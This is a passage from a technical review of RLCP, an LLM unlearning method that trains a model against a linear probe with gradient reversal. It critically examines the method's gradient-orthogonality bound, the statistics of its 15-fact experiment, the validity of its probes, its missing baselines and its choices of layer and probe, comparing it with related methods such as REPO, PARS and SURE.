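Other unlearning methods avoid the conflict by using different prompts for the two purposes. The KL baseline in *TOFU* raises the model's loss on the forget set and uses the KL term to compare the model with the original on the retain set, pairing each forget example with a randomly chosen retain example. *DUSK* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning documents that share some of their content, describes the same arrangement and calls KL a softer constraint than ordinary training on the retain set. In the Paris example, the KL term would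 keep the answers for Tokyo and Marseille close to the original model's, while the probability of "France" after "Paris is located in" could still fall.

RLCP's KL term covers the prompts whose answers the model should forget, so it also does not directly protect anything else. As printed, none of the four terms includes a prompt about another city or a reasoning problem. To keep the KL term on the Paris prompt, an engineer could leave "France" out of the comparison and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. The term would then preserve the relative chances of "the", "Europe" and the rest without preserving the probability of "France". Logging q during training would be useful with or without this change, since q cannot be worked out from the sum of the four losses.

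### The gradient orthogonality bound

If no term protects reasoning, something else has to explain why forgetting 15 facts should leave it unharmed. Peng and colleagues offer a mathematical argument. It starts from the angle between two gradients: g_recall, the gradient of the loss on recalling facts, and g_reason, the gradient of the loss on reasoning. If the two are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, a small step along one leaves the other loss unchanged. For a step of size η along g_recall, the bound has the form

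|change in L_reason| ≤ η · |cos| · ‖g_recall‖ · ‖g_reason‖ + terms of order η²

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the gradients and ‖g‖ is a gradient's length. The cosine is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 at right angles and −1 in opposite directions. With both lengths equal to 1 and η = 0.01, a cosine of 1 would allow a change of 0.01, while a cosine of 0.11 allows 0.0011.

Peng and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.11 between the two gradients, with a spread of 0.07 either way. This corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, which is close to a right angle. But two random directions in a space of 490 million dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.00005. If the measurement covered all the model's weights, the cosine between the gradients is about 2,400 times what chance would typically produce.

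The sign of the cosine also matters. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) gives the same one-step analysis for forget and retain sets in general. When the gradients of two losses have a positive dot product, a training step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. Unlearning reverses the step on recall, so if the cosine is positive, forgetting slightly raises the other loss. Each step that improves the other skill also slightly strengthens recall.

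#### One step or two hundred

The bound covers one small step, and RLCP takes about 200. If the cosine stayed at 0.11 and the lengths at 1, the changes would add up to 0.22. They would not cancel out, because with a spread of 0.07 the cosine is nearly always positive, so the small losses nearly always have the same sign. *AIM* (2026), which unlearns people's identities in a model that handles images and text, measured an average cosine of about −0.12 between its forget and retain gradients at the first update. Reversing the recall gradient gives RLCP a conflict of about the same size. *AIM* treats this conflict as a serious problem, arguing that damage to the retained content accumulates with each forget-only update, and adds a constraint that limits the damage per step.

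The gradients also change direction during training, so a measurement at one moment is a poor guide to later ones. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) averaged the cosine between the forgetting and retain gradients over 100 training steps while removing knowledge about cyberattacks. The average was negative for every method compared. The paper's own method, which keeps only the components of the forgetting gradient whose sign agrees with the retain gradient, had the weakest conflict. RLCP has no such filter and adds its gradients with fixed weights whether or not they agree.

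The bound also neglects terms of order η², which can add up over many steps. A model that already reasons well may be near a minimum of the reasoning loss, where g_reason is close to zero. The bound's main term is then close to zero at any angle, and the damage comes from the curvature of the loss. Suppose the reasoning loss is ½w² and the model starts at its minimum, w = 0, where the main term is exactly zero. One step of 0.01 raises the loss by only 0.00005, but 200 such steps in the same direction bring w to 2 and raise the loss to 2, which is 40,000 times as much.

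Peng and colleagues acknowledge part of this. Their proposition analyses an update with a single component, whereas RLCP's update combines several, and they describe the proposition's guarantees as necessary but not sufficient for the success they observed. Applying the bound to the actual procedure would require the cosine between g_reason and the weighted sum of all the gradients, including the probe's reversed gradient.

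#### Which skill the cosine measures

The measured cosine compares the gradient for recalling a country with the gradient for answering from context. Neither task involves mathematical reasoning. Completing "Paris is located in France. Paris is located in" takes little more than copying a word, whereas Peng and colleagues base their claims about reasoning on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. A model could use quite different weights for copying a word and for solving these problems.

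The bound is also least necessary for the context-answering skill. The RLCP term trains that skill at every update and can therefore repair any damage that forgetting does to it, but no term repairs damage to arithmetic.

A more relevant measurement would be the cosine between RLCP's combined update and the gradient of the loss on worked GSM8K solutions, computed at several points during training. This would take little compute on a model of this size, but it would still be a first-order estimate for single steps. Comparing the loss on those solutions before and after training, over enough problems to rule out chance, would measure the total change directly, whatever the angle between the gradients.

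## What the experiment found, and how much its numbers show

Peng and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct: the original, one trained with RLCP, and a baseline called Just-RAG. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up a text and adds it to the prompt. To make the baseline, they fine-tuned the model to answer from context, with the probe loss weight set to zero and the KL weight kept at 5.0. They used it to test whether this fine-tuning alone makes a model forget facts.

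| Model | Answers with context | Recall without context | Probe accuracy at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | not reported | 100% | 93.3% |
| Context-only fine-tuning (Just-RAG) | 100% | 95% | 88.5% |
| RLCP | 100% | 0% | 6.7% |

The researchers conclude that RLCP made the 15 facts linearly undecodable at layer 20, meaning that no linear probe there predicts them better than a constant guess. They consider this and the 0% recall strong evidence that the model's factual associations are "effectively suppressed". They don't claim that the weights no longer hold the facts, and they acknowledge that the experiment covered only 15 facts, one model with half a billion weights, one layer and linear probes.

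The drop in recall is too large to be a fluke of the small sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a simple interval for small tests. If every accuracy is equally likely beforehand, then after S right answers to N questions the true accuracy follows a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution. The middle 95% of that distribution runs from 0.2% to 21% for 0 out of 15, and from 79% to 99.8% for 15 out of 15. The usual textbook formula gives both results an error of exactly zero. These intervals leave out the variation between training runs, and they treat the 15 facts as independent although the model unlearned them together. Even so, something in RLCP clearly stops the model from answering these prompts.

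The perfect scores with context are harder to interpret. Training for both models included this kind of prompt, and without a score for the original model, it is unclear whether RLCP preserved an existing ability or added a new one.

### Fractions of fifteen

With 15 classes, guessing is right 1/15 of the time, or 6.7%. The original model's 93.3% is 14/15. The baseline's 95% recall and 88.5% probe accuracy don't match any whole number of facts out of 15, since the nearest possible scores are 86.7%, 93.3% and 100%. If all 15 facts were scored several times, 95% would take at least four rounds (57 out of 60) and 88.5% at least eleven (146 out of 165). Peng and colleagues may have averaged over training runs, wordings or passes through the data, but they don't say so. On both measures, the baseline differs from the original by less than one fact.

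The 6.7% score means the probe got exactly one of 15 prompts right. A probe that gives the same answer to every prompt always gets this score, while one that guesses at random for each prompt gets it only 38% of the time, with none right 36% of the time and two or more right 26% of the time. The score therefore fits a model whose 15 hidden states have become nearly identical, though it would also fit a model in which a single fact survived.

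### Which probe scored 6.7%?

Peng and colleagues don't say which probe they used for the last column. The training probe can't have produced all three numbers. The original model wasn't trained with a probe, and in the baseline the probe's loss had a weight of zero, so a probe trained by that loss would have learned nothing. They must have fitted at least one probe separately. The RLCP model's number could have come from any of three probes.

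One possibility is that the 6.7% comes from the probe used in training. If so, it shows only that the model learned to make that probe fail, and Elazar and Goldberg's experiments showed that a new classifier can succeed where the one used in training fails.

Another possibility is a probe fitted to the original model and then reused on the other two. The small drop for the baseline would fit this, because light fine-tuning moves the hidden states a little and a fixed probe then makes a few more errors. But a fixed probe can fail completely while the information is still easy to read. For example, *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) compares the hidden states for two contrasting versions of each test prompt, before and after unlearning. At layer 56 of the model QwQ, unlearning moved the average position of one version's states from +176 to −171 along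 the direction that originally separated the two versions. A probe tied to that direction would probably have misread them. Newly fitted probes still distinguished the versions with 93 to 99% accuracy, compared with 99% before.

The remaining candidate is a new probe fitted to the finished RLCP model. This would be the strongest evidence of the three, but how strong depends on which prompts were used to fit the probe and which were used to score it.

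### Why fifteen states are easy to tell apart

Suppose the fresh probe had one hidden state per fact and was scored on the same 15 states. A perfect linear probe is then easy to construct by hand. Let h(k) be the state for prompt *k*. Use h(k) itself as the weights for class *k*, and −½‖h(k)‖² as its constant. The score that a state *x* gets for class *k* is

score(k) = h(k)·x − ½‖h(k)‖² = ½‖x‖² − ½‖x − h(k)‖²

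The term ½‖x‖² is the same for every class, so the highest score goes to the class whose stored state is closest to *x*. Each of the 15 states is closest to itself, so the probe gets all 15 right unless two of them are identical.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under mild assumptions, different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token, and that training by gradient descent preserves this property. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate, but rounding would matter only if two states were extremely close.

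If the 15 states are in general position, a linear probe in 896 dimensions can fit any labelling of them, true or false. General position here means that no state is a combination of the others with weights adding up to one. The probe could, for example, fit labels that put Paris in Kenya and Tokyo in Peru. The same holds for up to 897 states, so a probe could fit nonsense labels even with 50 wordings of each fact, or 750 states.

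Hidden states in real models are usually spread out enough for this kind of fit. *RAPTOR* (2026), a paper on fitting probes from few examples, found that a linear classifier could separate its training examples without error in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer, including 26 of 28 layers for a dataset called "cities".

This makes the original model's 93.3% slightly odd, because a probe fitted thoroughly to 15 states and scored on the same 15 should reach 100%. Perhaps the fitting stopped early, or the scoring used different wordings from the fitting. The scoring can't have used different facts, because with one fact per class, the probe would never have seen the right label for a held-out fact and would score 0% on any model.

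A fresh probe scored on its own training states would therefore fail only if the states had nearly merged, which makes fitting very slow. Suppose that in the earlier example with one model weight and one probe weight, the model is frozen, the probe starts at zero and the step size is 0.1. Raising the probe's probability from 0.5 to 0.73 takes about 27 steps if the hidden state is 1, and about 270,000 if it is 0.01. A probe trained for a fixed number of steps would score at chance in the second case, but it would learn as fast as before if the states were rescaled first.

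Peng and colleagues describe something like a merger. They used t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional points on a flat page so that close neighbours stay close, and report that individual entities collapse into single "type centroids". On their account, the RLCP model still represents the word as a city but no longer represents which city it is. Another of their plots shows cities and fruits intermixed, which suggests that the type was lost too. Neither plot is conclusive, because t-SNE distorts distances and the plots come with no numbers. The fruits weren't among the 15 facts, so if their states really have mixed with those of the cities, RLCP changed much more than it was supposed to.

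Near-merged states could also explain the recall score. If all 15 prompts produced nearly the same state at the last token, the model would tend to give the same answer to all of them, and it would score 0% whenever that answer was not one of the 15 countries. The quickest way to check would be to look at what the RLCP model says instead of "France", but Peng and colleagues print no examples.

### Knowing which city, or knowing where it is

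Peng and colleagues describe their probe as predicting "entity identity", which suggests that its label is the city. If each of the 15 cities is in a different country, predicting the city and predicting the country are the same task, because renaming a class from "Paris" to "France" changes no weight, gradient or score. In that case, a probe that outputs "France" for the Paris prompt would not show that the model has learned where Paris is. A probe could reach 93.3% on a model that has never learned where any of these cities are, as long as the hidden state at the last token differs from city to city.

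A standard check for this problem is to give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe on those labels, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) did in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to encode random labels, so the probe has to learn them itself. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the baseline for interpreting a probe's accuracy.

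The check can't succeed because the 15 facts give no way to distinguish knowledge of the country from knowledge of the city. Shuffling the countries among the cities only renames the classes again, so a thoroughly fitted probe does equally well on the real and the shuffled labels. Its selectivity is therefore zero for every model, before and after unlearning.

A similar confusion can occur even with much more careful testing. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a linear probe distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32, and a permutation test put the odds of this happening by chance below 1 in 5,000. But the three kinds of problem also came in different formats, and this difference explained the whole result.

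Any model must also represent which city the prompt names. The prompt contains the word "Paris", and the model looks up its vector before the first layer, so a probe there can easily identify the city. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that reconstructs the entire prompt from the hidden states at a single layer. It works from left to right, trying vocabulary entries at each position until one reproduces the observed state. If being able to tell which city the prompt names counted as having the fact, unlearning could never remove the fact.

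The 6.7% shows at most that a linear probe no longer easily finds the city in one hidden state, at layer 20. Hiding the city may well hide France too, but it could also harm the model's other answers about Paris. Peng and colleagues report no tests of other questions about the 15 cities.

Using several cities per country would have shown whether the probe detects the country or only identifies the city. For example, one could fit the probe on Paris and Lyon, both labelled France, along with pairs of cities from other countries, and then test it on Marseille. Identifying individual cities doesn't help with a city that wasn't in the training data. To label Marseille correctly, the probe has to use something that the model's representations of French cities have in common.

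### Missing comparisons

Peng and colleagues announce a third comparison model, trained only to make the right answers less likely, with no context prompts, but they report no results for it. This is the most serious gap, because the negative cross-entropy term in RLCP also makes the right answers less likely and could by itself have produced the 0% recall. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) used plain gradient ascent on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. At the mildest of four settings, recall stayed at about 87%. At the other three, it was zero on all 360 test prompts, which the paper attributes to a general collapse of the model.

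The context-only fine-tuning baseline doesn't fill this gap, because it lacks both the reversed gradient and the negative cross-entropy. Any difference between it and RLCP could come from either term or both. Separating them would require training RLCP once without the negative cross-entropy and once without the probe loss. If recall stayed near 100% in the first run and fell to zero in the second, gradient reversal would have contributed little to the forgetting. The first run would also show whether the probe term can suppress the answer, which the calculation in the previous section left open.

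Peng and colleagues probed only layer 20. The work on deceptive behaviours, by contrast, fitted probes at every eighth layer from 8 to 64, used held-out prompts and compared the original model with the unlearned one. It found that an early layer had hardly changed while a late one had changed a great deal. If RLCP likewise changed mainly the late layers, a probe a few layers before layer 20 would still detect the countries. Peng and colleagues also did not run a relearning test, which fine-tunes the unlearned model briefly to see whether the facts return.

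An experiment with few facts can still avoid these gaps. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) uses only four invented facts to forget in each of its controlled runs. But it trains a reference model on the same data stream with those four left out, scores every model on wordings that appeared in neither the learning nor the unlearning, and compares the forgotten facts with 16 similar ones that no model saw. A fact counts as insufficiently forgotten if the model still treats it differently from those 16. A few invented cities would have made the same comparisons possible for RLCP.

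Others could fill most of these gaps, since 200 updates of a model this small need very little computing. They would have to write their own code, because Peng and colleagues link to none, and guess the details that the printed algorithm leaves out. Neither a replication nor a revised version of the paper seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### Does forgetting improve reasoning?

Peng and colleagues call the effect on reasoning the core finding of their paper. They offer two kinds of evidence for it.

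Peng and colleagues compared how attention heads at layer 20 distribute their attention in the RLCP model and in the baseline, for a prompt with context. The RLCP model put a weight of about 0.7 on the word that contains the answer, and the baseline less than 0.1. The entropy of the attention weights, which is higher the more evenly they are spread, was 0.90 in the RLCP model and 1.59 in the baseline. The researchers take this as confirmation that heads once used for memory now process context. But the baseline answers every context prompt correctly with its diffuse attention, so it must find the answer some other way, perhaps at another layer. The researchers also don't show that these heads were involved in memory in the original model.

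The second is a pair of school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. The RLCP model organizes its work under headings such as "Step 1" and "Step 2". The original model writes ordinary sentences, but it also shows its calculations and gets both answers right, 72 and 10. The RLCP outputs, as printed, break off before the final answer, so the examples show only a change of format.

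The problems are also a poor choice for testing reasoning. They are the first two in the copy of GSM8K's training set on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. EvalScope, a toolkit for testing language models, includes the Natalia problem as a worked example in its prompts. A model may well have seen that problem and its solution many times in training. The obvious experiment would have been to score all three models on GSM8K's separate test set of 1,319 problems.

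Peng and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that their evidence shows correlation, not causation, and that the KL term might have changed how wordy the output is. The baseline has the same KL term, so running it on the two problems would have given a first indication of whether that happened, but they print outputs only from the original model and the RLCP model.

Evidence from a larger model partly conflicts with this. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights. They removed the parts of its MLP weights to which the average loss is least sensitive, because the model uses these parts disproportionately for reciting memorised text. Logical reasoning and the ability to find facts in a supplied text survived the edit and occasionally improved. This fits the idea that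 recalling a fact and reading it from context depend on different weights. But arithmetic consistently got worse, as did the recall of facts. If arithmetic and facts share weights, removing facts is more likely to harm performance on GSM8K than to improve it.

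## Choosing the layers, the probe and the tokens

RLCP trains the model against a linear probe on the hidden state after layer 20. Peng and colleagues say they chose this layer by experiment, but they show no results for other layers and don't say which token the probe reads. Anyone applying gradient reversal to other facts or another model has to choose the layer, probe and tokens again. Theirs is the only published experiment that uses gradient reversal to unlearn facts, so most of the evidence on these choices comes from related methods for removing private details, training images, toxic language or memorised text.

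### What a deep probe changes

The reversed gradient reaches every layer up to the probe and none after it. A deep probe therefore seems better, since a probe at layer 20 can change the first 20 of the 24 layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, while a probe at layer 5 can change only the first five.

But training need not change every layer the gradient reaches. The MLP in layer 20 alone could make the probe fail by subtracting whatever represents "France" at the last token. Layers 1 to 19 would work as before, and a later layer could still retrieve the country.

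Measurements from a related method, REPO, suggest that training changes later layers more than early ones. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) used gradient reversal to make language models less toxic, with the classifier after the last layer. REPO changed the weights from the middle of the network onwards far more than the early ones. If RLCP behaves the same way, most of its changes come after the early MLP layers that enrich "Paris".

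A shallow probe is of little use at the last token, "in", because attention moves the country there only in later layers, so there is no information to hide yet. Placing the probe at "Paris" makes more sense, but hiding information there affects every answer about the city.

### Two teams, two answers

SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in language processing. One of its 2025 tasks was to make two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, forget chosen texts. The organisers had first fine-tuned the models to memorise invented stories, personal details of invented people and some real documents. Two teams reached opposite conclusions about which layers to target.

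In *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Agrawal and Huang (2025) ran causal tracing on 125 questions about personal details, such as a person's social security number. Restoring hidden states in layers 0 to 5 brought back the right answers, so they trained only those layers. Their loss made answers in the forget set less likely and those in the retain set more likely.

On the 7B model, training all the layers erased every forget answer but left only 34% of the retain answers correct. Training only layers 0 to 5 left 15% of the forget answers and kept 95% of the retain answers. Within those layers, training only the MLPs erased more than training only attention, leaving 29% of the forget answers rather than 61%. Agrawal and Huang's results favour training the early layers over training the whole model, but they did not try a group of later layers, so the results don't show whether early layers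 work better than late ones.

Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used a version of RMU, the method that pushes hidden states towards a random vector. On the 16-layer 1B model, they tried every run of three consecutive layers. Layers 12 to 14 had the best final score, which is the average of three parts:

| Layers | Forgetting and retention | Resistance to membership inference | General knowledge | Final score |
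|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.547 | 0.062 | 0.244 | 0.284 |
| 5–7 | 0.637 | 0.357 | 0.262 | 0.419 |
| 12–14 | 0.565 | 0.835 | 0.261 | 0.554 |

Membership inference uses a model's loss on a text to infer whether the text was in its training data. The late layers had the best overall score because of this component. Layers 5 to 7 were better at forgetting the right texts and keeping the others, and the general-knowledge score was close to the 0.25 expected from guessing for every choice of layers. The scores also look noisy. Layers 10 to 12 scored 0.282 for forgetting and retention, while layers 9 to 11 and 11 to 13, which each share two layers with that run, scored 0.574 and 0.582.

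Even without the noise, the two results would be compatible, because Agrawal and Huang changed the early weights that help to produce an answer, while Dosajh and Sanghi disturbed the late hidden states that carry it to the output. Either intervention can stop the model from answering. But the late one leaves the weights in layers 0 to 11 unchanged, including any that link a person to a phone number, so it may be good enough for suppressing a fact but is a poor starting point for removing it.

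### Where the answer forms

Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, directly tested where a model stops building an answer and starts delivering it. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU's invented authors and another on all but the 5% to be forgotten. They then asked the second copy about the authors it had not been trained on and, at one layer, replaced its hidden state at the last token with the first copy's.

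Without the transplant, the second copy predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, presumably because many words in an answer follow from the question or from grammar. With the transplant, it predicted 100% correctly. This is hardly surprising at the last layer, since almost nothing after it could change the answer. The informative measure is the earliest layer from which the transplant works at every layer onward. From there, layers that never learned the fact can still turn the hidden state into the right word.

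This boundary varied widely from one input to another, so a fixed probe at layer 20 probably suits some facts better than others. If the answer for one city forms at layer 22, the probe may detect little for training to hide, and layers 21 and 22 can still complete the answer. If the answer for another city forms at layer 14, layers 15 to 20 only pass it on, and changing them may disrupt how they pass on other answers.

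Kim and colleagues choose a layer for each input in their unlearning method. They project the hidden state at every layer through the output matrix and take the first layer from which the correct word ranks highest at every layer onward. They then train the model to make the hidden state at that layer orthogonal to the word's vector in the output matrix. As with a reversed gradient, the forgetting loss changes only the layers up to and including that one.

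On TOFU's largest forget set, the method scored 0.72 for matching the retrained model with Llama-3.1-8B, while the best competing method scored 0.16. With a 3B model it scored only 0.16, below a competing method's 0.37. Still, finding the boundary takes only one run of the model per prompt, so it would be an easy way to choose where to put a probe.

Other comparisons mostly favour middle and late layers:

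- *Forgetting Only What Matters* tested Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU's questions about real-world facts. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports that updating one late layer cut a score for remaining knowledge from 5.80 to 2.35. Updating eight layers, mostly middle and late ones, cut it to 1.30 with no loss of utility. Early layers forgot less and cost more.
- *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also found that acting on earlier layers made results on TOFU worse.
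- *KUDA* (2026) found no advantage in depth as such. The best targets were layers whose MLPs had a large causal effect on the answer, while layers dominated by attention forgot little and damaged the model.

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing hardly predicted where an edit would succeed, but they traced individual facts. They also found, as *KUDA* did, that the choice of layer mattered a great deal. The two results may be compatible, since tracing may help to choose a layer for a whole set of facts even if it is of little use for any one of them.

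None of these studies trained a model against a probe, so they don't establish which layer suits RLCP. Running RLCP once with the probe at each of the 24 layers would compare them directly and take only about 4,800 updates of a small model.

### What the probe should tell apart

A training probe does not have to predict the fact itself. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training*, trained an image classifier against a probe that predicts whether the network saw an image during training. The method, SURE, minimises

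L_keep(retain images) + λ · L_probe(forget images and unseen images)

with a reversal layer between the network's final features and the probe, a small two-layer network. The unseen images come from the same distribution as the forget images.

SURE aims to make the network represent the forgotten images as it would images it has never seen. This is closer to the retrained-model standard than RLCP's aim, because a retrained model would still have ordinary features for those images, as it does for others it wasn't trained on. In one set of tests, SURE's accuracy on the forget images differed from a retrained network's by an average of 1.0 percentage point, compared with 2.0 to 4.2 points for three other methods.

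For facts, the equivalent would be a probe that separates the 15 cities from cities the model has learned nothing about. The model could then still represent which city a prompt names, as long as it processed that city like an unfamiliar one. A fair comparison set would be hard to find, because an invented name differs from "Paris" in more than its missing country. A probe could detect that "Paris" is a common word, and training would then push the model to make that undetectable too. Using invented cities for both groups would avoid this problem.

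SURE also needed more updates than other methods, especially when the forget images came from many classes at once. Sepahvand and colleagues suggest that a separate probe for each class might help, though this would require training and storing more probes.

### Linear or two-layer probes

REPO brought this approach to language models. It targets toxicity, which is a behaviour, not a fact: the model is meant to stop producing a kind of language that can appear after almost any prompt. The training data contain 24,576 prompts, each with an ordinary continuation and a toxic one. A discriminator, which is a probe with two classes, reads the hidden state of every token after the last layer and predicts which kind of text the token came from. The objective is

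min over θ, max over φ:  α · L_retain(θ) − (1 − α) · L_dom(θ, φ)

L_dom is the discriminator's loss, averaged over tokens. L_retain is the KL divergence from the original model on the prompts with their ordinary continuations. The printed algorithm trains the discriminator in a separate step with its own learning rate, an update that the printed version of RLCP lacks.

Sepahvand and colleagues compared a linear discriminator with one that has a middle layer of 16 units. They used GPT-2 small and scored toxicity with an automatic detector:

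| Discriminator | Toxicity on new prompts | Toxicity on prompts like those in training | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.512 | 0.281 | 28.0 |
| Linear | 0.240 | 0.136 | 28.3 |
| Two layers | 0.191 | 0.102 | 28.2 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The linear discriminator alone achieved 85% of the reduction in perplexity on new prompts. Adding a second layer achieved the rest and took almost no extra compute, because the discriminator is tiny compared with the model.

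One likely reason is that the two-layer discriminator can push the hidden state in more directions. The gradient that a linear probe sends back is

∂L/∂h = sum over classes c of (p(c) − y(c)) · W(c)

where p(c) is the probe's probability for class *c*, y(c) is 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise, and W(c) is the row of weights for that class. The factors p(c) − y(c) add up to zero. With two classes, the gradient therefore always lies along a single line, W(1) − W(0). With a middle layer of 16 units, it can lie anywhere in a space of up to 16 dimensions and can differ from token to token.

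If each city is in a different country, RLCP's linear probe has 15 classes, so its gradient can cover 14 of the 896 dimensions. RLCP may therefore gain less from a second probe layer than REPO did. RLCP also has so few examples that a linear probe can already fit any labels, so adding cities per country and wordings should come before adding layers to the probe.

The loss that protects other behaviour also mattered. Sepahvand and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with an objective in the style of SURE too, which reduced toxicity on new prompts only to 0.375 and raised perplexity to 34.0. They credit REPO's better result to combining the token-by-token KL term with the adversarial term. REPO's KL term, unlike RLCP's, applies to text whose content the model should keep.

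### One token, every token or an average

In another variant of REPO, Sepahvand and colleagues averaged the hidden states over short segments of text before passing them to the discriminator. On a sample prompt, this spread the changes to the model's hidden states over many tokens instead of keeping them on the toxic words. They report a worse balance between removing toxicity and preserving other behaviour, but give no figures.

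The spread results from averaging. If the discriminator reads the mean of *n* hidden states, each state receives the same gradient, 1/n of the gradient for the mean, so the toxic word is pushed no more than the "the" beside it. When the discriminator reads tokens separately, each token gets its own gradient, which is larger where the discriminator is more sensitive to that token's state.

This favours reading tokens separately, but copying REPO directly would not work for facts. Suppose the toxic continuation becomes "France" and the ordinary one "Japan":

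- to forget: "Paris is located in France"
- to keep: "Paris is located in Japan"

The model predicts the country from its hidden state at "in". That state is identical in the two sentences, which differ only in the next word, so the discriminator receives the same state once with each label. If it gives probability *q* to the first label, the two gradients are proportional to *q* − 1 and *q*, so they cancel once the discriminator has learned to output *q* = ½. REPO then has no direct effect at "in" on the fact stored in the model. Its KL term also covers the whole prompt, so it would even help preserve "France" as the answer.

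REPO can work for toxicity because toxic continuations run over many words. Making the states after a toxic word resemble those after an ordinary word can stop the model from producing more toxic text. This doesn't apply to a one-word answer, because no later words of the answer remain to be changed.

For facts, the probe has to compare different prompts, as RLCP's does, and the experimenter has to choose which token it reads. A probe at "in" targets the answer just before the model gives it, but can leave the enriched state at "Paris" intact. A probe at "Paris" targets the source of the answer, but risks damaging other answers about the city. The fact can most easily survive a single probe by remaining at the other token, and reading both would prevent this. Reading every token adds little in a short prompt. In a longer one, it also includes the words before the city's name, and their states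 cannot contain the country.

### Several layers and decoders that write text

Later layers can rebuild a signal that was removed at an earlier one. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, saw this in Pythia-70M, which has six layers. After layer 4, they deleted a direction in the hidden states that distinguishes memorised texts from paraphrases, but the distinction had partly returned by layer 6. Training against a probe at one layer may therefore remove less of a fact than the probe's accuracy suggests.

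Reisizadeh and colleagues call their method of training against text-writing decoders at several layers PARS, for Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression. Each decoder is a matrix that turns a hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The objective is

min over θ:  L_f(θ) + α · L_r(θ) − (β / number of probed layers) · L_p(θ, φ*(θ))

L_f makes the forget answers less likely at the output, and L_r is the ordinary loss on the retain set. L_p adds up the decoders' losses on the forget texts, and φ*(θ) stands for the decoders that read the current model best:

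φ*(θ) = the φ that minimises L_p(θ, φ)

PARS has the minus sign in its objective, so it is adversarial without necessarily using a reversal layer, but the effect on the model is closely related. At φ*, a small change to the decoders leaves their loss unchanged to first order, so the last term's gradient with respect to θ is the same as if the decoders were fixed. A reversal layer behind fully trained decoders would send back exactly this gradient. PARS differs from RLCP in that it assumes the best possible reader at each step, uses several layers and uses a different kind of reader.

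Reisizadeh and colleagues chose layers 8, 10, 12 and 14 for a model with 1 billion weights, and layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 for one with 7 billion. These are all in the second half of the network, where answers tend to be complete. Training used 50% more memory for the small model and 15% more for the large one, and each run took two hours longer, which doubled or tripled its length.

The decoders are also large. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, each would have 896 × 151,936 weights, or about 136 million, compared with 13,455 for RLCP's probe. Four of them would have more weights than the model itself. A decoder this large could easily learn 15 facts on its own, so PARS, like a two-layer probe, needs many more examples than RLCP used.

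As printed, the decoders' loss also covers every token of the forget text, so training pushes the model to hide ordinary words such as "located" along with the sensitive ones. L_r has to prevent this from damaging the model's general language ability. Restricting the loss to the answer tokens would avoid much of the problem.

### One direction per layer

A stronger probe or more layers put pressure on a larger part of the hidden state, which the model also needs for other things. Rupa and Andy go the other way and constrain a single direction at each layer. Their method, probe-geometry alignment, was designed for memorised text. It uses pairs consisting of a memorised passage, such as the opening of a well-known software licence, and a paraphrase that the model has not memorised. The objective is

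min over θ:  λ_c · L_clean(θ) + λ · average of ( ŵ(d) · [h(d, memorised) − h(d, paraphrase)] )²

The average runs over all pairs and all chosen depths *d*. L_clean is the loss on ordinary text, h is the hidden state at the last token, and ŵ(d) is the unit-length direction that a linear probe at depth *d* uses to tell the two kinds of text apart. On Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy refit this direction every 25 steps because it changes as the model is updated.

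The difference between two hidden states in this model has 512 components, but the penalty depends on only one number calculated from them. Suppose the difference had just two components, (3, 4), and the probe read the first. The penalty would be 3² = 9, and training would shrink only the 3. A penalty on the full vector would be 3² + 4² = 25, and training would shrink both components.

The squared penalty should also make training steadier, because it is smallest when the difference along ŵ is zero, whereas a reversed gradient keeps pushing the difference past zero until the probe adjusts. However, probes fitted afterwards could still find the signal with its sign reversed.

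#### What the narrower penalty costs

Rupa and Andy compared their penalty with one on the full vector, measuring both in nats, the unit of natural log-probability. Suppressing recall by 3.25 nats per token makes each memorised token about 26 times less likely on average.

| Penalty | Recall suppressed (nats) | Capability lost on other text (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, λ = 1 | 3.25 | 0.055 | 59.4 |
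| Full vector, λ = 0.1 (best of four settings) | 4.76 | 0.532 | 8.96 |
| Full vector, λ = 1 | 5.44 | 1.781 | 3.05 |

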